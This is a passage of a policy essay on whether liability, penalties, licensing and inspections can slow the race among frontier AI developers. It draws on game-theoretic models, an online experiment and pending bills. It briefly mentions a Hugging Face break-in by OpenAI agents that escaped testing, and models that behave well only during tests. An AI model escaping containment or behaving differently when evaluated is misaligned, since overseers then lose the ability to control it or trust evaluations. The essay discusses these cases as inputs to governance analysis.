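The missing bolts were a factory mistake, whereas MCAS was a design failure, so the later accident doesn't prove that the causes of the crashes remained. But it happened after the crashes had cost Boeing more than $20 billion, the company had replaced its chief executive, and a former employee had stood trial. Airlines pay most of a plane's price when they receive it, so the financial losses may have given Boeing another reason to speed up deliveries.

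After the panel blew off, the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the planes a month until quality improved, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The limit made it harder for managers, whoever they were, to respond to financial pressure by speeding up production.

### OpenAI without Sam Altman for five days

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The episode shows what can happen when someone tries to use their legal power to remove an AI company's leader, though the board was not penalizing him for a particular harm.

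The board controlled a charity that controlled the business, so its duty was to the charity's mission rather than to investors. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said that he had withheld information and given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. After the removal, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the decision. WilmerHale found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

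Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and relied on its models for important products, but had no seat on the board. On Monday it announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft, which according to the letter had promised jobs for everyone, unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed it.

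The staff also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt without Altman. Thrive and other investors wanted him back because their shares might lose most of their value if all the staff left. Altman said he owned no shares, so his financial stake doesn't explain what happened.

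By late Tuesday, OpenAI had announced an agreement for Altman to return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

It is hard to tell how much the money mattered. In their letter, the employees accused the board of incompetence and of undermining OpenAI's mission, and did not mention shares. Many employees admired Altman and had heard no convincing explanation for his removal. Some might have signed without the share sale, though Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave far more credible.

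A court could probably have kept Altman out for longer than the board did. A legal ban on running AI companies would still have applied to him at Microsoft, and employees threatening to resign would have had less power over a judge than over the board. But whoever replaced him would still have needed to keep the staff and investors, who wanted the company to stay valuable. Six months after Altman returned, OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model at issue in Florida's lawsuit.

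### When the threat changed people's conduct

The New England bankers with more to lose lent less recklessly, and their banks took on less debt relative to their capital. Personal liability therefore made bankers choose borrowers more carefully and also limited how fast their banks could grow with other people's money, which is the effect that matters most for a race. The bankers made these decisions themselves, and a failed bank could hardly pay their debts for them.

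The military doctors could change their conduct too, because they decided which tests to order. A Wells Fargo branch employee could choose not to open a fake account but had no power over the sales targets, and Forkner had no power over Boeing's contract with Southwest. Penalizing people in their position can make them more honest in their own work, but it can do little to change decisions that others make.

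Companies often try to give executives a personal stake by paying them in shares. Executives then share in the gain if a risky release succeeds, but if it fails, the most they can lose on the shares is their value. The New England bankers also gained from successful risks, but after a failure they could lose property they had kept outside the bank. A founder whose wealth is nearly all in an AI developer's shares has much less to lose outside the company, so even unlimited personal liability would add little to what the founder already loses when a release fails.

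## Why a penalty for harm can leave the race to deploy unchanged

The deterrence formula includes the price of a safeguard but not what a developer loses if the safeguard takes time to install and a rival releases first. In a race, that loss can be much larger than the price.

### When a safeguard delays the release

The earlier $120 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 4% to 1%, which saves $300 million in expected damages for a developer that is certain to pay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that installing the safeguard also delays the release by three months, and that the delay shifts $400 million of profit to a rival. The safeguard now costs the developer $520 million, more than the $300 million it saves, so the developer doesn't install it even though it is certain to pay for any harm.

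Liability would still be enough if the delay cost the developer less than $180 million. Above that, damages have to exceed the harm. The safeguard lowers the chance of having to pay damages by three percentage points, so a developer that would lose $520 million by installing it will do so only if damages for the $10 billion harm exceed about $17.3 billion. A negligence rule that required the safeguard would give a stronger incentive than strict liability, because installing it would save the developer the whole $400 million in expected damages, but the developer would still lose $120 million more than it saved.

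Most of the developer's loss is the $400 million that the rival gains, which is not a loss to society. Society spends $120 million on the safeguard and avoids $300 million of expected harm, so it gains $180 million, minus whatever users lose by waiting three months for the model. If users would lose more than $180 million, the early release is the right decision. The gain would also shrink if the rival's model were just as dangerous and more people used it because of the delay.

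A court could in theory add the value of the lead to the damages, but it would have to estimate how much profit the developer would have lost by being careful, which courts don't normally do. Multiplying damages by 1/q would not add this value, because q is already 1 here. The higher award would also be too high for a developer with no close rival, which would then spend up to $520 million to prevent $300 million of harm.

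If a court can take away the profit from an early release only after a harm, it will do so just 4% of the time, and the developer's expected loss will be only $16 million. Taking the profit whenever a developer skipped the safeguard, whether or not anyone got hurt, would remove the reason to rush, but the court would then be enforcing a safety rule.

The rival faces the same decision. The table shows what the developer can expect if both companies always pay for the harm they cause and a company that releases early takes $400 million from one that waits.

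| Developer's expected result (invented numbers) | The rival rushes | The rival installs the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer rushes | –$400m | $0 |
| The developer installs the safeguard | –$620m | –$220m |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is $220 million better off rushing. The same is true for the rival, so both rush and lose $400 million each, when they could have lost $220 million each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would prefer that neither did. The companies in this example already pay for every dollar of harm, which is all that the standard theory requires of liability.

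### How a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

In that example the harm falls on other people. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a simple model to show why developers might not be more careful even if a catastrophe could also hurt them.

Two competitors are racing to release artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can. Whoever releases first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V to its owner. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each competitor D. In the simplest version, the loser of the race gets nothing from a safe system. The two positions are then worth:

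- Leading: π·V − (1 − π)·D − I
- Following: −(1 − π)·D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)·D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever π·V is greater than I. The release threshold, the value a system must reach before a developer prefers releasing it to waiting, is therefore I/π, which does not depend on D.

With invented numbers, let I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, so the release threshold is 10/0.8 = 12.5. If a system is worth 20, a developer that releases it expects to lose 14 (16 − 20 − 10 = −14). If the developer waits and its rival releases, it expects to lose 20. It therefore releases, although both competitors would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region".

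| Situation (invented numbers) | Calculation | Release threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A race without a penalty | 10/0.8 | 12.5 |
| A developer with no rival, counting only its own losses | (10 + 0.2 × 100)/0.8 | 37.5 |
| The best outcome for both competitors together | (10 + 0.2 × 200)/0.8 | 62.5 |
| A race with a penalty of 50 for a catastrophe | (10 + 0.2 × 50)/0.8 | 25 |
| A race with a penalty of 200 for a catastrophe | (10 + 0.2 × 200)/0.8 | 62.5 |

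If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the best threshold for both competitors would rise to 512.5. Without a penalty, the threshold in a race would still be 12.5, so neither competitor would wait any longer before deploying.

This result depends on what happens when a competitor waits. Tan compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not launch its missiles can expect peace to continue as long as the other side fears retaliation. The possible harm from a war is then a reason only against striking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI model, if a competitor waits, its rival releases instead, with the same chance of catastrophe.

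### What a penalty does in the same model

A penalty that only the leader pays does not cancel out. If the leader owes P after a catastrophe, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)·P)/π. A penalty of 50 doubles it from 12.5 to 25, and a penalty of 200 raises it to 62.5, the level that is best for both competitors. Liability can therefore change the race in this model, but a penalty that is too small still leaves developers releasing too early.

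Tan's rule sets the penalty at twice the loss each competitor suffers, which is 200 here. The doubling depends on who gets the money. In Tan's version, the penalty doesn't change the loser's position, so it must replace both competitors' losses in the leader's calculation. If the leader instead had to compensate the loser, a payment of 100 would be enough. The leader would bear its own loss of 100 as well as the loser's, and the loser would have less reason to rush because it would be compensated. Ordinary damages may therefore do more than a fine of the same size, if the victims include the rival and somebody is left to pay them.

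The model also counts everything the winner gains as a gain to society. In the delay example, most of the winner's profit came from the other company. If half of V comes at the loser's expense, losing the race is worse, so the threshold without a penalty falls to about 8.3. The best threshold rises to 125, because society gains only half of what the winner does. The penalty needed to reach it is 700 instead of 200. If AGI would let one company or country take markets or power from the others, as many people in the race seem to believe, the penalty would have to be several times larger than Tan's rule gives.

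To put this into practice, Tan proposes that the leader put up money before release, through a catastrophe bond or an account held by an independent custodian. Tan describes the leader forfeiting the money if it releases a system without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. This does not match the formula, in which the leader loses the money only after a catastrophe, which happens 20% of the time in the example. If forfeiture were certain, the developer would need to deposit only 40 to reach a threshold of 62.5.

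That makes the proposal look more affordable than the formula implies. But it also means a certified developer pays nothing, so the penalty no longer affects when the developer releases its system. Any improvement has to come from certification making the system safer, and the deposit works as the penalty for breaking a licensing rule.

Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, which is the most extreme case of firms being unable to pay. He argues that a smaller deposit would still help, even against the worst disasters, because a developer cannot tell at release whether a hidden flaw would cause a survivable accident or something far worse. A rule that makes the developer look for flaws therefore reduces the chance of both. This argument is reasonable if the certifier can find the flaws that matter. Tan also concedes that a developer might willingly forfeit the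 deposit in return for complete dominance, so he would combine it with a scheme for sharing the prize.

Malo Bourgon told Canadian legislators that liability would not end the race to superintelligence. He reached that view without a formal model and, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, warned that he was speaking a little outside his field. He also thought liability would be hard to apply separately to each industry, since an AI system that helps discover drugs could also help with hacking or with dangerous biological compounds. Tan's model offers a reason to doubt that liability would end the race, though a large enough penalty would change the incentive if a developer could pay it and expected courts to still be working.

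### Developers who think they are the safe ones

So far both competitors have had the same chance of building a safe system. But many developers believe they are more careful than their rivals. Such a developer expects that if it waits, a more dangerous system will arrive in place of its own, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out when it compares deploying with waiting.

Suppose a developer puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, with the other numbers as before. It thinks going first prevents an expected loss of 5 (0.05 × 100), so its release threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D were 200, the threshold would fall to zero, and the developer would release a system with no commercial value to keep the rival from going first. So the developers most worried about a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry.

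Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and cites public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples of the reasoning behind it. Each developer may sincerely believe it is safer than the others, but they can't all be right. In the example, the motive raises the penalty needed to reach the best threshold from 200 to 225. The increase is modest, but it assumes the developer judges its own system's safety correctly. A developer that overestimates its own safety also expects to pay the penalty less often than it will.

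For the same reason, Tan doubts that the race would slow after a "warning shot", the accident people often hope will frighten everyone without destroying much. In the model, such an accident persuades developers that D is larger than they thought. This changes nothing if they consider themselves equally safe, and speeds them up if each considers itself safer than the others. A warning shot helps only if it leads governments to introduce penalties or change the prize.

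The Hugging Face break-in partly tests this prediction, and OpenAI's pause afterwards doesn't fit it neatly. However, the company now knew that its own agents could escape, so it had learned something about π as well as D, and a lower π raises the threshold. The pause shows that an accident can slow one developer for a while, which the simplest version of the model leaves out, but testing stopped for only two weeks.

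### An experiment with a rival and a prize

Researchers can't easily observe how real developers would behave if only the penalty changed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a simpler version of this situation with people they recruited online. They paired participants to play companies developing a technology and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

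In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points right away. A participant who chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 points, while the opponent earned 0.6. They earned 2 points each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and participants who tied split the prize.

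A participant who had chosen Unsafe and then won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. This resembles a penalty that falls only on the careless winner rather than a catastrophe that everyone shares.

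The payoffs show how a race can weaken the effect of even a severe penalty. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the opponent always chooses Unsafe. A participant who always chooses Safe loses and keeps 5.4 points. One who always chooses Unsafe ties and earns 68 points, but in the 90% group has only a 10% chance of keeping them. That averages 6.8 points, which is still slightly better than choosing Safe. In the 60% group, the average is about 27 points. If the opponent always chooses Safe, a participant who does the same earns 59 points, while one who always chooses Unsafe averages about 12 in the 90% group.

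Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected participants in the 90% group to choose Safe more often than those in the 60% group, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected participants' general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that participants were not behaving as the original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption says the opposite, but the statistics and the discussion both support this result.) So the size of the penalty seemed to matter at the low end, where raising the maximum from 10% to 60% went with more caution. Raising it further to 90% had no measurable additional effect.

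The findings about competition came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing. The clearest pattern was that participants copied their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round were a little over twice as high. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

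The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen Safe, those further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the difference was statistically significant only in an analysis that also accounted for first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are only associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

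Every participant had a rival, and there was no comparison group facing the same risks without one, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. The stakes were also tiny, and no participant had a board, investors or lawyers. The experiment does provide some evidence that people respond less to a penalty once it is already severe, and weaker evidence that they pay more attention to their rival than to the penalty. If developers behave the same way, one careless release could make others more likely, whatever damages they expect courts to award.

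### If safety costs only money

Older economic models give less reason to worry about competition. Trout reviews them and reports that they show surprisingly little interaction between liability and the number of competing firms. In the simplest ones, competition doesn't make firms careless, even when the victims are strangers, as long as the firms pay for the harm.

In the safeguard example, without the delay, a careful developer spends $120 million and expects to pay $100 million in damages, while a careless one expects to pay $400 million. The careful developer has lower total costs, so it can charge less and win customers from the careless one. If being late also loses the careful developer $400 million, its total rises to $620 million, and the careless developer can charge less instead.

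The disagreement therefore depends on whether safety work costs a developer money or makes it fall behind in the race. Hiring more people to monitor a model after release need not delay anything, and liability can encourage it even in a fierce race. Testing a finished model for another three months does delay its release. Some safety work, such as Trout's example of stopping a model from making things up, even wins customers.

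Trout's review includes several exceptions to the traditional result. One is a market in which the first firm gains a lasting advantage and spending on safety does less to secure that advantage than other spending. Trout doubts that requiring developers to hold more assets would help in such a market. He thinks Altman and Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. This is only his intuition, but the delay example supports it, because the developer there rushed even though it could pay everything it owed.

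He also describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms try to avoid bankruptcy. A firm that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may take more care than society needs, while one that mainly fears weak sales takes too little, because spending on safety brings it closer to failure. A young AI company that must grow quickly to keep its investors resembles the second kind of firm. A large, profitable technology company such as Google has more to fear from a lawsuit, so the same damages could restrain it more than they would a startup.

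Tan's model doesn't explain how much safety work developers do, because it takes the chance that a system is safe at release as given. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives. The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. So developers can end up in something like Tan's suicide region even when they are free to spend more on safety.

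Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity among 24 risks. The experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. These figures are opinions about how dangerous racing is and don't show whether liability would slow it.

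### If the penalty takes away speed

In another group of models, some penalties work quite well in a race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who need a fixed number of steps to win a large prize. Those who ignore safety move s times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The probability of a setback is p for developers who never take precautions. Developers gradually copy whichever approach earns more.

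When the prize is close, the outcome depends on s and p. If everyone rushes, the prize arrives s times as fast and survives with probability 1 − p, so rushing is better for the whole group when s·(1 − p) is greater than 1. But caution spreads by imitation only when 3·s·(1 − p) is less than 1, because a rushing developer also takes the whole prize from a careful one. If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these conditions give three ranges of p.

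| Chance of a setback | Better for the group | What developers end up doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Rushing | Rushing |
| 33% to 78% | Caution | Rushing |
| Above 78% | Caution | Caution |

A setback that falls on the careless developer works much like certain liability, so the model implies that a large enough private loss can stop a race, but that a smaller one can fail to do so over a wide range. The online experiment used the same speed advantage, and its 60% and 90% groups fell on either side of the 78% boundary. Those groups behaved almost identically, which is evidence against a boundary this sharp, at least for people playing a short game.

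Han and colleagues also let a regulator catch careless developers and take away what they earned in that round. When the prize is close, this makes little difference. In a typical version of the model, the prize is worth 10,000 and takes 100 steps to reach, so it averages 100 per step, while the ordinary market offers only 4 per round. A developer who is caught loses only a share of that 4, which is too little to discourage it from chasing the prize. When the prize is very far away, ordinary earnings matter more than the prize, and a good chance of getting caught makes developers careful. How well moderate fines work depends on how soon developers expect to win. A company that believes AGI is a year away has less reason to fear them than one that expects to sell ordinary products for decades.

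A penalty that slows a developer down works better. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes careful developers who can slow down a careless one by refusing to work with it or by reporting it to the authorities. This also slows the careful developers, but caution can still win even when they lose as much speed as the careless one. If the careful developers are willing to bring both sides to a complete stop, caution wins throughout the middle range in the table.

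The result fits the delay example, in which the developer rushed because three months were worth $400 million. An order delaying its next release by three months would cost it about as much as it gained by rushing, and nobody would have to calculate the amount. Courts and regulators can impose such penalties. California has asked for an injunction against OpenAI, and the Federal Reserve's growth cap on Wells Fargo held back the bank's expansion for seven years. But an order issued after a harm comes too late to deter a developer that expects the first release to decide the whole race.

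In this model, rushing is better for everyone when the chance of a setback is below 33%, so strong penalties then hold back useful technology. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding careful developers when nobody yet knows how large the risk is, and punishing careless ones when it is clearly high. The model also has competitors impose the penalties, and they may have selfish reasons for wanting a rival to slow down.

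### If a rival might hold back too

Tan assumes that the rival will release. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead considers two countries that have not yet committed to a course. Each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and it will be more dangerous if the winner hurried. If being first is worth more than the perceived danger, both countries are likely to hurry. If the perceived danger is greater, they may still hurry, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable.

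A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this and Tan's result can both be true. Two countries are racing, and winning is worth 40. If they choose the same pace, they have equal chances, and if only one hurries, it is sure to win. If the winner hurried, both countries suffer an expected loss of 30.

| First country's expected result (invented numbers) | The other country hurries | The other country holds back |
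| --- | --- | --- |
| The first country hurries | –10 | 10 |
| The first country holds back | –30 | 20 |

If the other country hurries, the loss of 30 happens whatever the first country does, so it doesn't affect the first country's choice, as in Tan's model. The first country then does better by hurrying too. If the other country holds back, hurrying would create the danger, so the full loss counts against hurrying and the first country does better by holding back. The outcome is therefore stable if both countries hurry or if both hold back, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

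Tan similarly explains the difference by saying that the RAND model describes a choice players make before the race begins, while his own describes players already in it. Both situations may exist at once, since companies are racing to release today's models but could still agree not to build certain kinds of system. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also think holding back is possible. They call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", because the belief that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage also implies that racing to build it risks a war between great powers or a system nobody can control.

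Liability can affect which outcome the players reach. In the table, an expected penalty of more than 20 for hurrying would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side did. If the shared loss were 10 instead of 30, then without a penalty, hurrying would be better whatever the other side did. A penalty of just over 10 would then keep two cautious players cautious, but stopping two that were already racing would still take more than 20. A government can therefore use a smaller penalty if it acts before a race starts.

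Courts can impose such penalties on companies they have power over, but no court can make a rival country pay. Suppose only the first country's developers face an expected penalty of 25, so they hold back. When the shared loss is 30, the other country gets 20 by holding back and 10 by hurrying, so it holds back too, and a penalty on one side slows the whole race. When the shared loss is 10, the other country gets 20 by holding back and 30 by hurrying, so it hurries and wins. Whether strict liability at home slows the race or gives the other country the lead therefore depends partly on how dangerous that country thinks the technology is.

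## Rules that bind every developer at once

In the earlier delay example, both developers rushed, although each would have been better off if both had spent three months installing the safeguard. A law that requires both to install it produces that better result, because both release three months later and neither takes the other's customers.

The companies can still compete just as hard under the rule. A developer that was a month ahead before the delay is still a month ahead after it, and being first is worth just as much unless taxes or profit sharing reduce the prize. Each developer would therefore still gain $220 million by secretly skipping the safeguard, so somebody has to check that they use it. If inspectors would catch a violation nine times out of ten, a fine of about $245 million would remove the gain. Damages would have to exceed $17.3 billion to do the same, because a court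 can award them only after a disaster, and most careless releases don't cause one.

But a common rule also delays models that were already safe. If users lose more from the delay than the safeguard saves, the rule does more harm than good across the whole industry.

### Shavell's four tests

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four questions for choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

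Liability works better than regulation when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, since a regulator that guesses wrong will demand too much care or too little. Frontier developers know far more than anyone else about how they train and test their models. But a regulator that receives incident reports from every developer can learn things that no single developer knows, and governments hold secret information about weapons. Developers may also underestimate their own risks, as van der Merwe and colleagues argued.

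Ability to pay favours regulation for the largest harms, because no developer could cover the cost of a pandemic. A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit varies more, because it depends on how easily the harm can be traced. The Hugging Face break-in was easy to trace, but many other AI harms are not.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to supervise every company, including those that would never have caused harm. Frontier AI is unusual because there are so few companies to supervise. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) puts the number at roughly five. Testing their models well would be expensive, but the total cost would still be small compared with a harm of $10 billion.

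The choice between liability and rules therefore depends on the size of the harm. Liability is well suited to a chatbot that gives one customer bad advice, but a model that could help somebody make a pathogen is a better case for rules. Shavell thought that most dangerous activities called for both.

### Approval before release

A licensing rule bars developers from releasing a model without approval. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would do this for advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two House proposals, the SAFE AI Act and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. All three, none of which is law, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

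When nobody knows whether a model is safe, MONITOR would hold it back. The version of FRONTIER that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have let it go ahead unless the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding, and the secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

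A 90-day suspension could erase a three-month lead. But to order one, the secretary would need evidence of imminent danger, which a hidden flaw doesn't provide. An approval rule therefore works better for the worst risks, although it will also hold back a larger number of harmless models.

The United States has had something close to an approval rule since June. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualified for oversight (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Taking part was supposed to be voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions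 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI was next. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted.

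These actions show that a government can stop a release within days, but they did little to reduce the penalty for caution. A common rule reduces that penalty because every developer knows in advance that its rivals will face the same delay. In June one company lost its best models while its competitors kept selling theirs, so the order worked more like a penalty on an individual firm. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the system as "arbitrary, post-hoc". The administration reportedly completed its framework for such models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Without access to the framework, developers can't design their testing to meet it.

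Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect write this practice into law. The main improvement would be a published procedure that applied to everyone.

### Inspectors inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would also face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

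The American nuclear regulator already stations resident inspectors at the plants they oversee. It limits how long each inspector may stay at one plant, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

The best evidence that inspections work comes from ordinary workplaces. Their effect is normally hard to measure because inspectors go where accidents have happened, which makes inspected workplaces look dangerous. California's safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in hazardous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, relative to the comparison group. There was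 no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

That is a substantial benefit for an occasional visit, and it matters for the race because the inspected firms did not fall behind. But the inspectors knew what a dangerous workplace looked like, and injuries were common enough to count. An evaluator at an AI company could easily notice that a test environment had an open connection to the internet, though it is much less certain that they could recognise a model that behaves well only during tests.

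### Who should do the testing

Regulators that know less than the companies they regulate may approve dangerous models or block safe ones. To address this, MONITOR and FRONTIER would use private specialists, called independent verification organisations, instead of government testers. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports this approach, arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet, so a government agency could not simply run them. Competing verifiers would have a reason to invent them.

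The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* adds that a verifier would need a good reputation to attract customers, and that the Commerce Department could take away its licence for biased or shoddy work. It predicts that developers will avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive. But in a race, a developer may also avoid a thorough one, because the verifier that finds the most problems delays its customers the most.

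Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group reported much more honestly, and the plants then polluted less.

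The July version of FRONTIER required each of the largest developers to "retain" a verifier, which resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. It also required a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common fee would be a more direct remedy. However, repeating a verifier's measurements would catch fewer errors than repeating an auditor's pollution readings, because a model's danger is much harder to measure.

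Government testing avoids the problem of developers choosing their own examiner. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. But it warns that an approval requirement binds developers only to the extent that the regulator has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would need a lot more of both. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* suggests that FRONTIER has a similar weakness.

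Neither arrangement rules out capture, in which companies gain influence over the rules that are supposed to restrain them. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. A company can sincerely support regulation and still prefer the kind that burdens it least. Resident inspectors are especially vulnerable to capture because they depend on the company's staff for explanations and may hope to work there later.

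### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

Approval and inspection apply to a particular model, but the SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs to the development". CAISI could require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Limiting how much a developer's models can improve in a given period would directly reduce the incentive to race. Suppose two developers have models that score 100 and 80 on an agreed measure, and the second is considering a rushed training run that might raise its score to 120. If the law allowed each developer to gain only 10 points in six months, the second would gain little from rushing, because it couldn't use most of the improvement. Unlike the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo, this limit would also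 apply to competitors.

The same limit stops the weaker developer from catching up while both grow at the permitted rate, so the leader might welcome it. A fixed ceiling would eliminate the lead, because the weaker developer could reach it too.

CAISI would also have to decide what to measure. A test score can jump because a developer trained its model for the test, and an ability that nobody thought to test for can grow unnoticed. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same computing power. Another House proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. CAISI would probably have to do this tracking before anyone could set a sensible limit.

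Hashim and colleagues see delay as the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect. If the bill passed tomorrow, developers could release several more generations of models before the growth limits applied.

### Voluntary accords

Companies can promise to be careful without any new law. The White House accord of September 2026 depends on the developers' consent. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

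In a letter to Senate leaders that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called developers' recent transparency commitments a step forward but objected that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) liked the idea of independent monitors inside the companies but wanted a law to require them at every company.

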